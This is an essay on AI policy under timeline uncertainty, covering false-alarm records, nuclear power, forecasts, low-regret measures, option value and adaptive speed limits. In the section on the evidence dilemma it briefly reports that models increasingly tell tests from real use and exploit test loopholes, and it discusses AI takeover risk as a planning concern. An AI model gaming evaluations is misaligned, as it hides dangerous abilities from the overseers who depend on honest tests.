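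Winter and Bullock rely on the rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That rule is reasonable for most technologies, but it is little help in judging one that they themselves compare to nuclear weapons. Defenders of precaution worry mainly about the rare technology that differs from the rest, and historical averages are a poor guide to it.

### When a regulator overestimates a catastrophe

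Governments that weigh probabilities can get them badly wrong in either direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models a regulator who greatly overestimates a catastrophe. In the paper, a "red line event" is a catastrophe whose expected loss is high enough to make the regulator prohibit or delay AI.

The model draws on an American terrorism insurance programme. The programme gives insurers a detailed story about an attack that has never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, an agency would write stories about one kind of catastrophe at a time. Separate underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would estimate the probability and cost of each story, and the agency would keep a running average of the expected losses.

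Suppose the first nine stories have an average expected loss of $2 billion a year, and the regulator will delay AI if the average passes $5 billion. The tenth story describes a disaster costing $10 trillion. Frightened underwriters give it a 1% chance each year, so its expected loss is $100 billion. This raises the average to $11.8 billion, and the regulator delays AI. If the same story had come fortieth, after 39 stories averaging $2 billion, the average would have risen only to about $4.5 billion. If calmer underwriters had given the tenth story a 0.1% chance, the average would have been $2.8 billion.

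Carpenter and colleagues reach the same conclusions in general form. False alarms are more likely early in the process, when each story has more influence. If the storytellers and the underwriters are both too anxious, the regulator may do worse than one who never held the exercise and overlooked the danger. Separating the two groups helps when the underwriters are more sceptical of stories about larger disasters.

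They call this part of their analysis "a first cut", and it is theoretical and uses no data. Without a real disaster to check against, nobody can tell whether the underwriters are sceptical or complacent. Averaging also weakens correct alarms as much as false ones. If the 1% estimate was right, a regulator that was the fortieth to hear the story would carry on when it should have stopped. The practical advice is still good, because people who have spent months imagining a disaster are probably not the best judges of how likely it is.

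### The record of false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often regulators act against dangers that turn out not to exist. The agency's earlier volume of case studies had covered only warnings that governments ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they considered suitable.

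Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They compiled 88 cases in health and environmental policy that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

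| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms were the 1976 swine flu vaccination, the cancer warnings that the American government required on saccharin from 1977, its reluctance to approve food irradiation, and its 1971 decision to have farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in full force. The harm was mainly economic, though the vaccination also caused deaths. The federal government spent $100 million on the vaccination programme and probably about as much again on the more than 4,100 lawsuits it led to. Hansen and Tickner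 also credit the false alarms with some benefits, including a national disease surveillance system after 1976. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers and that the fear of them is misplaced.

The count does not support such a broad conclusion. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), for labelling highly uncertain risks as "real". According to Cox, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide false alarms even if there were many.

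The 32 unsettled cases matter even more than the disputed ones. The definition counts none of them as false alarms, although some may become false alarms as evidence accumulates. Without the 24 cases that the review excluded for other reasons, 64 remain, of which between 4 and 36 (6% to 56%) could be false alarms.

Even a precise figure would not show how often regulators raise false alarms, because the 88 cases are complaints, mostly from a handful of works by critics of regulation, rather than a sample of regulatory decisions. The case studies of ignored warnings were not a sample either, so the two collections cannot show which error is more common. The definition also leaves out excessive regulation of a real but modest risk, which is the error critics of AI regulation often have in mind.

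Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They also suggest that false alarms may be rare because regulators are slow to act and try hard to avoid false alarms. If so, the record comes from governments that took few early precautions, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if they took many more.

They also say that governments can quickly correct unnecessary regulation. Officials did halt the vaccination within the year, but correction was slower for food irradiation. The American government withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies had suggested harm, and did not begin to approve new uses until the early 1980s. The review shows that critics of precaution often call something a false alarm when the danger was real or the evidence was still unclear, but it does not establish how much needless precaution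 there has been.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of precaution that went too far, and it is one of the 88 cases. Critics argue that fear of accidents stopped countries from building reactors and left them burning more coal, which is more dangerous. The comparison with coal is well founded. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, nuclear power appears to cause fewer deaths than coal per unit of electricity, even counting projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. The article cites a National Research Council study that found replacing the 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more premature deaths a year.

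The number of reactors that precaution prevented is harder to estimate. In a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) found that the growth of nuclear power slowed dramatically after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, especially in democracies. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports their estimate that the world has 389 fewer plants as a result, and that people in democracies have lost more than 318 million years of life to the resulting air pollution, about 141 million of them in the United States.

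These figures assume that construction would otherwise have continued on its earlier trend, which is doubtful for the United States. Hansen and Tickner point out that American utilities had begun to pull back from nuclear power even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. By September 1974, they had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later, they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Fuel prices and inflation had weakened their finances, loans had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Reactors ordered earlier were still opening in the 1980s, so the trend before Chernobyl overstates how many would have opened later without the accident.

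Hansen and Tickner cite this history and the problem of radioactive waste as reasons not to call nuclear power a false alarm. They also note that the American halt in construction was never official. But economics and precaution overlap as explanations, because opposition and regulation can raise the cost of a plant. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that American states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, and presents this as suggestive evidence that local opposition affected the economics. Precaution is therefore probably partly to blame for the missing reactors, though much less than the figure of 389 implies.

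The slowdown also increased one of the dangers it was supposed to reduce. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the economists' paper, found that construction delays in democracies kept older and less safe reactors in use for longer. American fossil fuel groups also took advantage of the fear. Makarin and colleagues found that these groups gave much more money to congressional campaigns after Chernobyl, and that their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power.

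All this is evidence against the premise that excessive precaution wastes only money and time, but it doesn't support leaving a dangerous technology unregulated. Winter and Bullock believe that overregulation of nuclear energy has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, but they add that almost nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. Governments could at least apply different rules to nuclear power stations and bombs. Restricting only the dangerous uses of a general-purpose AI model is harder, because the same model may be useful in a hospital and dangerous in an attack.

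Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023. Germans still disagree about whether to regret it. In March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called abandoning nuclear power a strategic mistake, according to Infostart's *Németországnak nem kell Ursula von der Leyen új iránya* (2026). Germany's environment minister, Carsten Schneider, replied that the exit had made the country safer and that wind and solar power were cheaper. Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed with von der Leyen but said the decision could no longer be reversed. People who argue for planning on short AI timelines usually describe an AI disaster as irreversible and precautions against it as temporary, but the precaution Merz described had become permanent.

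## Choosing actions when the arrival date is uncertain

An alternative to planning for the earliest plausible date is to plan for the whole range of plausible dates. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) recommends this in *Broad Timelines*. He argues that most people should have broad timelines, which spread the probability over several decades, rather than short or long ones.

Ord's first reason is that well-informed people still disagree, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that almost everyone who disagrees is mistaken. His second is that many forecasters have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but his forecast, as reproduced by Ord, has a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential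 term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% after that. A government that planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong term.

Ord's median forecast is that AI will arrive by 2038 that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years ahead.

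Disagreement justifies a broad forecast only if the people who disagree are about equally reliable. Todd found that people who expected fast progress in capabilities have recently been more accurate than the rest, so they probably deserve more weight than a simple average would give them. But most forecasters were also right to expect little economic effect so far, and Ord's milestone requires large effects on the world, so a long tail of late arrival dates is easier to defend for that milestone than for the automation of coding.

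### A book that may come out too late

A book about the dangers of AI takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, print and bring to people's attention. Ord puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at about one in five, though he used to think there was no time to write another such book. If the book is worth V when it appears in time and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 0.8 × V.

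A five-year project therefore needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as one that produces its benefits immediately. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would need to be more than twice as valuable, because AI would probably arrive within five years. Some projects could still meet that standard, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

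Founding a research field, completing a doctorate and training students all happen on this timescale. Ord recalls that ten years ago one acquaintance was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But this success was picked in hindsight, and fields that came to nothing are harder to remember.

The calculation also leaves out what else the author could have done with the five years. Relatively few people work on AI safety now, so an extra person may achieve more today than later. Ord acknowledges this and says it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

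### Multiplying probability by leverage

Someone choosing between projects needs to know how likely AI is to arrive at a given date and how much good each project would be expected to do if it did. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls this expected good "leverage". Multiplying a project's leverage for a given date by the probability of that date gives the date's contribution to the project's expected value.

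Many people who work on AI safety think short timelines deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them. If AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work makes more difference. The risk that AI systems seize control from people is probably higher too, so there is more risk to remove.

Forethought accepts both points but disputes the conclusion. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later dates allow more time to learn and to gather money and staff. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 in the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other donors would also have those years to notice the problem, which may leave less for the movement to do.

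Forethought mainly adds that preventing a takeover achieves more if a good future follows. Two Forethought authors each estimated the chance of a near-ideal future by multiplying four probabilities. They estimated each probability assuming that no takeover happens and that the conditions above it in the table are met.

| Condition | First estimate, 2027 | First estimate, 2035 | Second estimate, 2027 | Second estimate, 2035 |
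|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The second author is far more pessimistic, but which date to prepare for depends only on the ratio between the values of preventing a takeover at each date. That value is 29% higher in 2035 than in 2027 by the first author's estimate, and 54% higher by the second's. Both authors rate it lower in 2045 than in 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

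Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that AI research will be automated around 2027 and a 30% chance that it will happen around 2035. The team can prepare for only one of these dates. Preparing for 2027 would reduce the risk of AI takeover by 2 percentage points if automation happened then, while preparing for 2035 would reduce it by 1 point if automation happened then.

| Date prepared for | Probability | Risk reduction | Value of success | Product |
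|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.20 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2035, success equally valuable | 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2035, first estimate | 0.30 | 1 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| 2035, second estimate | 0.30 | 1 | 1.54 | 0.46 |

The team should prepare for 2027 on the first estimate and for 2035 on the second, so the estimates of two co-authors on the same note lead to conflicting recommendations. They consider the method more important than the figures, in which they have little confidence. They say that estimates made on another day could easily have favored the short timeline.

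Some people will also reject the adjustment itself. For example, a government whose main duty is to protect its present citizens may not care whether the distant future is near-ideal. It would then value success equally at each date, and the original argument for short timelines would regain much of its force.

Forethought's advice depends on the kind of work. It thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now should probably concentrate on early dates, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. It advises funders to focus closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well quickly. For people working on problems that would remain even without a takeover, such as AI-assisted coups, it tentatively suggests dates around 2045, because a takeover would make their work useless and is less likely on long timelines. By December 2026, the earliest of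 the three dates was only about a year away, so even direct work had little time left to have an effect.

Leverage also falls as more people prepare for the same date. If a second team could reduce the 2027 risk by only 1 further point, its work there would be worth 0.20, about half of what it could achieve by preparing for 2035. The two teams should then prepare for different dates, even if they agree about the forecast. Ord recommends this kind of specialisation in an interview with Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. For example, Ord says a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but could be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

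### Whether preparing for an early date does harm if AI comes late

Some AI safety researchers accept that timelines are broad but still think most of their colleagues should prepare for early arrival. They argue that early arrival is easier to plan for because the world would still resemble the present one. They also expect much the same work to be useful if AI arrives later. A method for catching AI models that misbehave will still be useful if powerful AI takes another 15 years, whereas a programme for teenagers will achieve little if powerful AI arrives next year. People can start the slow projects later if AI turns out to be late.

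Forethought partly agrees, since people who prepare for early arrival build a research community that can later turn to other problems. But postponing slow projects has a drawback, because some of them need years of thought however much money is available. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union proved to each other that they were getting rid of nuclear bombers by sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway, where spy planes could see them. Ord thinks that people usually find such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many who call an agreement on AI impossible to verify have spent less than a day on the question.

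Critics also argue that preparing for early arrival can do harm. They say Anthropic and other companies have reasoned that powerful AI is coming soon, so careful developers should be among the leaders and must therefore build leading models. In the critics' view, this speeds up the race. Others reply that such companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever their justification. That may be true, but the companies also need donors, investors and staff, and belief in a short timeline can lead people to help who would otherwise have refused.

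Ord also worries that a company may compromise its principles to please the current government, or that safety advocates may compromise theirs to please the leading company. These bargains make more sense if the same people will be in charge when transformative AI arrives, which is unlikely if it arrives in 2035. Preparing for an early date probably does little harm when it produces tools and trained staff, but it can do a lot of harm when it speeds up development or ties people to allies who may soon lose importance.

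### Actions meant to suit every date

Many writers on AI policy look for actions that are worthwhile whether AI comes soon or late, so that they don't have to choose between dates. Clark's term for these actions, "no regret", is a little too strong, because such an action can be worth its cost even though the same money would have done more elsewhere.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish policies that are robust across scenarios from timeline-contingent ones, which make sense only if AI arrives within a certain period. Their robust policies include government technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. They expect these to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology, because none relies on a particular design.

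Doing nothing yet about jobs is a timeline-contingent policy, not a neutral one, because it depends on AI taking long enough for governments to see the effects and respond. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance can take years to set up.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, offer 23 "low-regret" recommendations on behalf of the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. They were responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. IFP set five conditions for its recommendations:

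- they target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- they slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- they cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- they do not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- they do not create a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

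The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas. IFP wants companies to disclose more about automated research, the government to gain more expertise, and officials to write guidelines for a period of very rapid progress. It also proposes technology for verifying agreements, better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, a longer American lead over China, and groundwork for international cooperation. Many of the measures are cheap compared with what the industry spends. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, would receive at least $84 million a year. An early-warning system for new pathogens would cost $80 million a year and would also help in a pandemic unrelated to AI.

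In *Import AI 468* (August 2026), Clark welcomed the list and compared AI development to a car with an accelerator but no brake.

Winter and Bullock call their proposal for lavish spending on the ability to regulate AI later "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with any confidence what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to govern it.
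3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption is the main reason to start now. If a government could recruit experts and pass sensible rules within six months, it could wait. The second assumption explains why Winter and Bullock prefer general abilities to detailed rules. They illustrate the danger of detailed rules with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built the base for a leading model with a final training run that apparently cost less than $6 million. A regulator could have changed the limit much faster than the legislature.

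Their first measures are rules on reporting and transparency, protection for whistleblowers, and better recruitment. They point out that a federal reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have required only about five companies to each send one email every few months.

| Proposal | What it is meant to withstand | Limit on cost | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's list of 2025 | Arrival in 2030, 2035 or 2040 | Minimal measures | Outside evaluators, economic monitoring, chips and electricity, company security |
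| Sarma and colleagues | Different dates and different kinds of AI | Useful in every scenario | Government expertise, evaluation, tracking of progress, international forums |
| IFP | Automated research and its dangers may never come | Low cost or clear side benefits | Disclosure, verification, cyber and biological defence, export controls |
| Winter and Bullock | Different dates, abilities and dangers | Almost none on public money, but negligible burdens on innovation | Reporting, whistleblower protection, evaluations, recruitment |

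All four proposals include better evaluation of AI systems, which seems useful to governments whenever powerful AI arrives. The proposals differ in the uncertainties they are meant to withstand. Clark considered only when powerful AI would come, while IFP also considered whether the danger would come at all. Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would be redundant if progress stopped and it became clear that transformative AI was not coming.

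An action can suit any arrival date and still have a large downside. Some campaigners for an indefinite pause in AI development say their proposal does not depend on timelines, because they would want it whether dangerous AI were two years away or ten. But if AI could have been developed safely, the pause would be an enormous mistake on either timeline.

The effort put into a measure matters as well as its type. Company security appears on both of Clark's lists because a measure can be worthwhile at one level of effort whatever the arrival date, but at a higher level only if AI arrives early.

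### Chips, power plants and export controls

Chip factories and power plants are the most doubtful entries on these lists. Clark included them, Sarma and colleagues want investment in computing infrastructure to continue whatever the timeline, and IFP asks Congress to make power lines and data centres easier to build. But computing power is one of the main ingredients of more capable AI, and IFP says the leading companies now use more of it to develop their next models than to serve the public. Building more computing infrastructure could bring forward the danger that the other measures are meant to prepare for.

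The earlier threshold formula does not capture this because it treats the probability of early arrival as fixed. Suppose new plants and factories raise that probability from 30% to 35%, and early arrival would cause a loss of 80. The expected loss rises by 4, so the investment is worthwhile only if its other benefits exceed its cost by more than 4.

IFP argues that a larger American lead would give AI companies more time for safety work, because those far enough ahead of their Chinese rivals could move computing power to it from automated research. They could also use the lead to build stronger models, and the investment alone would not stop them. Some of the investment would also come too late if advanced AI arrives early. New transmission lines take about ten years on average to plan, approve and build, so a line started now would probably open around 2036 unless Congress speeds up the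 process.

Some regret is also possible if AI arrives late. IFP proposes a fund, paid for by data centre developers, to protect other electricity customers if the grid is extended for a data centre that is never built. The fund is a sensible precaution, but it would be unnecessary if the investment were certain to pay off.

Whether this investment is low-regret therefore depends on which danger people fear most. Those who mainly fear that China will take the lead can support it on almost any timeline, but those who mainly fear that AI will advance faster than people can control it may regret it more than any other item on the list.

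Export controls look more like a bet on early arrival than a measure that suits every date. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and so a lead of roughly eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines could raise the ratio to well over 100 and add several months to the lead. But Ord warns that by 2035 the controls may have backfired, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry and will have given it 13 years to do so. IFP's focus on the machines partly addresses this, since China cannot easily make advanced chips without them, but China may overcome that barrier in 13 years even if it cannot in three.

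### Whether the ability to regulate leads to heavier regulation

A government with more inspectors, information and legal powers may be more inclined to use them. Winter and Bullock call this the objection to "giving the government a hammer" and admit it is legitimate. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that collecting reports or hiring engineers gives officials little power to abuse. They also expect an unprepared government to regulate more harshly in an emergency, because it will have less information and fewer options.

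IFP similarly worries that a public backlash against AI could produce crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, and hopes that better preparation would give politicians more precise options. Both arguments are plausible, but neither comes with evidence on how often prepared governments show more restraint than unprepared ones. The 1976 swine flu programme suggests that preparation may not bring restraint, since officials decided to make the vaccine and to use it at the same time. Winter and Bullock also say that regulation is usually hard to reverse, which makes any premature use of the new powers more damaging.

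The risk of regret varies a lot between measures. Hiring a few more experts at a testing centre commits the government to very little. A working system for verifying limits on AI research would remove one of the main practical objections to imposing them. Clark wants the option of slowing down, but people who expect governments to use that option needlessly may prefer not to create it. They would object to the system even if it worked perfectly and cost taxpayers very little.

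Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend a large expansion of emergency powers, although such powers could be very useful in a crisis. One reason is that, in their view, the American Department of War has misused such authority to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. This choice makes their approach safer if the government is untrustworthy, but weaker if AI becomes dangerous very quickly.

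### Measures that are too weak for early arrival

A measure can be worthwhile no matter when AI arrives and still leave people badly exposed. The security programme in the earlier example left the company 70 better off if AI arrived in year 2. Suppose a smaller programme pays for itself by stopping ordinary theft, but prevents only a tenth of the loss of 80. If AI arrives in year 2, the company gains 8 and has no reason to regret the programme. But if it took no other measures, it is 62 worse off than it would have been with the larger one.

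"No regret" therefore fairly describes the small programme, but a plan limited to that programme could still lead to regret. Clark made this point in 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that measures of this kind are no longer enough. Winter and Bullock likewise accept that governments may have to regulate rather than merely prepare if transformative AI is imminent and the public is already in serious danger.

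If timelines are short, small steps are most useful when they speed up larger steps. Security guidelines, for example, can save months when a company later needs much stronger protection. Small steps do harm if politicians treat them as a substitute for larger ones, because a long list of small measures can make the problem look under control.

Even a well-chosen measure can take effect too late. In August 2026, IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, by the end of the year, which left about four months to prepare. Among other measures, IFP proposed a national effort to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software, which would take three years. The effort is still worth making, because the attacks will continue and the models will improve. But anyone who needed protection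 by December also needed faster measures, including some they would regret if the danger came later than expected.

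## Waiting for evidence and deciding in advance what would count

People who are unsure when powerful AI will arrive can put off a burdensome precaution until they know more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to wait. In the classic example, people who leave a wild valley alone can still build there later, but they cannot restore it if they build and regret it. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, which economists call option value. A comparison of costs and benefits on present evidence leaves it out.

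### When waiting pays

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model. Each year that the model is public brings benefits worth 10. If the model is dangerous, each year also brings damage of 30. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, so the expected value of publication is 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 per year, or 2 over two years. On present evidence, the company should publish.

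Now suppose that tests will show within a year whether the model is dangerous. A company that waits will publish the model only if it is safe, so it has a 70% chance of gaining 10 in the second year. Waiting is worth 7, far more than publishing immediately. Without the tests, waiting would be worth only 1, so the option value is 6.

This result depends on nobody being able to recall published weights. If the company could withdraw the model after a bad test, publishing immediately would bring 1 in the first year and an expected 7 in the second, or 8 in all, and the company would have no reason to wait. A company that offers a model only through its own servers is in roughly this position.

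### Rules that are hard to undo

Opponents of early regulation can use the same argument. Suppose a legislature is considering a ban on publishing such models and thinks there is a 40% chance they are dangerous. The ban gives up benefits of 10 a year and prevents damage of 30 a year if the models are dangerous, so it is worth 2 a year, or 4 over two years if nobody can repeal it. If legislators wait for the tests, they have a 40% chance of a net gain of 20 in the second year, which is worth 8, so they should wait too.

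But that assumes the ban will still work a year later. If the company publishes the weights in the meantime, a later ban achieves nothing, and even a permanent ban would have been better than waiting. The best choice in either case is an immediate ban that ends after a year unless the tests show danger.

| | Permanent ban now | Wait for the tests | Ban now that ends after a year if the model is safe |
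|---|---|---|---|
| Company could withdraw the model | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Nobody can recall the weights | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Both sides can therefore appeal to irreversibility, but a bad law is easier to undo than the release of a model's weights, because a legislature can repeal the law, whereas nobody can delete the weights from every computer that holds a copy. Still, repeal is often slow, as it was with the American restrictions on food irradiation. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out new competitors, and the officials who enforce it may defend it to protect their jobs.

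### How much warning a precaution needs

Waiting for evidence keeps a precaution available only if the evidence comes early enough to act on. If a ban takes 18 months to pass and the evidence arrives 12 months before the harm, legislators have to start six months before it does. When timelines are short, this is often the strongest objection to waiting.

AI companies have needed a long time to prepare their own precautions. According to Anthropic (2026), the company wrote the first version of its safety policy in September 2023 and activated the policy's stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 20 months later. By June 2026, Daily Sabah reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing new models roughly every four to six weeks. At that pace, a company that took 20 months to build safeguards after first seeing a danger would release more than a dozen models before the safeguards were ready.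 A company in a hurry could work faster, but probably not fast enough to finish before its next release.

Often only part of a precaution takes a long time to put in place. For example, a government can set up retraining and better unemployment insurance early and decide later how heavily to use them. Similarly, Sencer could have had the swine flu vaccine made in 1976 but waited to vaccinate people.

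Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. If this is always the case, a company that waits for conclusive evidence about its current models may never get it.

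### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review commissioned by governments and guided by more than 100 experts. AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend any particular policy.

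Some findings suggest that waiting for evidence is becoming less informative. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without proof of danger, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

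The British scholar David Collingridge described an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. People lose control gradually as they come to rely on the technology, so the Collingridge dilemma can arise without a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues add that premature rules can also become entrenched.

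The easy stage may already be over for some kinds of AI, since at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. It has probably not ended for AI that conducts research with little human involvement, because few people outside the AI companies depend on it yet.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes are easy to correct. The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, suggests that governments could do this by funding research into several designs for AI systems, so that a less harmful alternative exists if the dominant design causes trouble. Gans cites nuclear power as a warning, because military needs rather than safety or efficiency drove early choices of technology, which then proved hard to abandon. Funding alternatives would cost less than a ban,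 but an alternative design will be of little use if it is years behind the dominant one when the danger appears.

### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to adopt AI slowly, mainly because they assume different things about how people learn that AI is harmful.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that spreads through several sectors while society learns about its risks over time. The best path is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. Evidence accumulates in this model whether or not anyone uses the technology, so delaying adoption forgoes some benefits but doesn't slow learning.

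Gans assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. In the model, the planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods.

Take the earlier example of an AI product that brings benefits of 10 a year and has a 40% chance of causing damage of 30 a year, and suppose people can withdraw it at the end of the first year. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of −2 in the first year. The expected value in the second year is 6, because people keep the product only if it is safe.

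| How people find out whether it is harmful | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal it, whether or not anyone uses the product | 4 | 6 |
| Only full use reveals it | 4 | 0 |

In the second row, people who wait learn nothing, so the product still looks like a bad bet a year later. They never adopt it and never discover that it was probably safe. Gans concludes that even a somewhat pessimistic planner should adopt a reversible technology quickly to learn about it.

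If adoption is irreversible, the advice depends on the planner's initial view of AI. An optimist, who expects AI to do more good than harm on present evidence, should hold back a little to avoid being stuck with a mistake. A mild pessimist, who would otherwise avoid AI altogether, may want to try it on a small scale. With the same figures but a 30% chance of harm, the best first step in Gans's model is to adopt the product at about 58% of full scale. A company can limit adoption this way for a product it runs itself, but not for a model whose weights it publishes.

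Gans writes mostly about harms such as misinformation, job automation and disruption to education, and leaves existential risk to other models. The harms Gans covers depend on how millions of people respond, so laboratory tests may not reveal them. A new social media algorithm, for example, can look harmless in a short trial and still change behaviour after its release. For a pathogen or a system that escapes human control, learning through use could mean learning from the catastrophe itself. Laboratory tests are therefore the only acceptable source of evidence about such dangers, and the case for delay is strong as long as people learn from the tests. If models can recognise the tests, people may learn little from a delay unless they use it to improve the tests.

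### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. In each period the company decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. It knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too willing to take risks because it captures more than its share of the gains or does not bear all the harm.

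Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now, then raises or lowers the cap as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company chooses its own pace and pays no tax.

They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The proof assumes that the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If such a company still chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it probably has private information that society would also want it to act on. The regulator therefore only has to stop the company from going too fast.

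They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy that both has such a guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it with a better one. Economists call this second property time consistency. It matters for AI because companies and governments often announce strict measures for a distant stage and then, when they reach it, would rather not carry them out.

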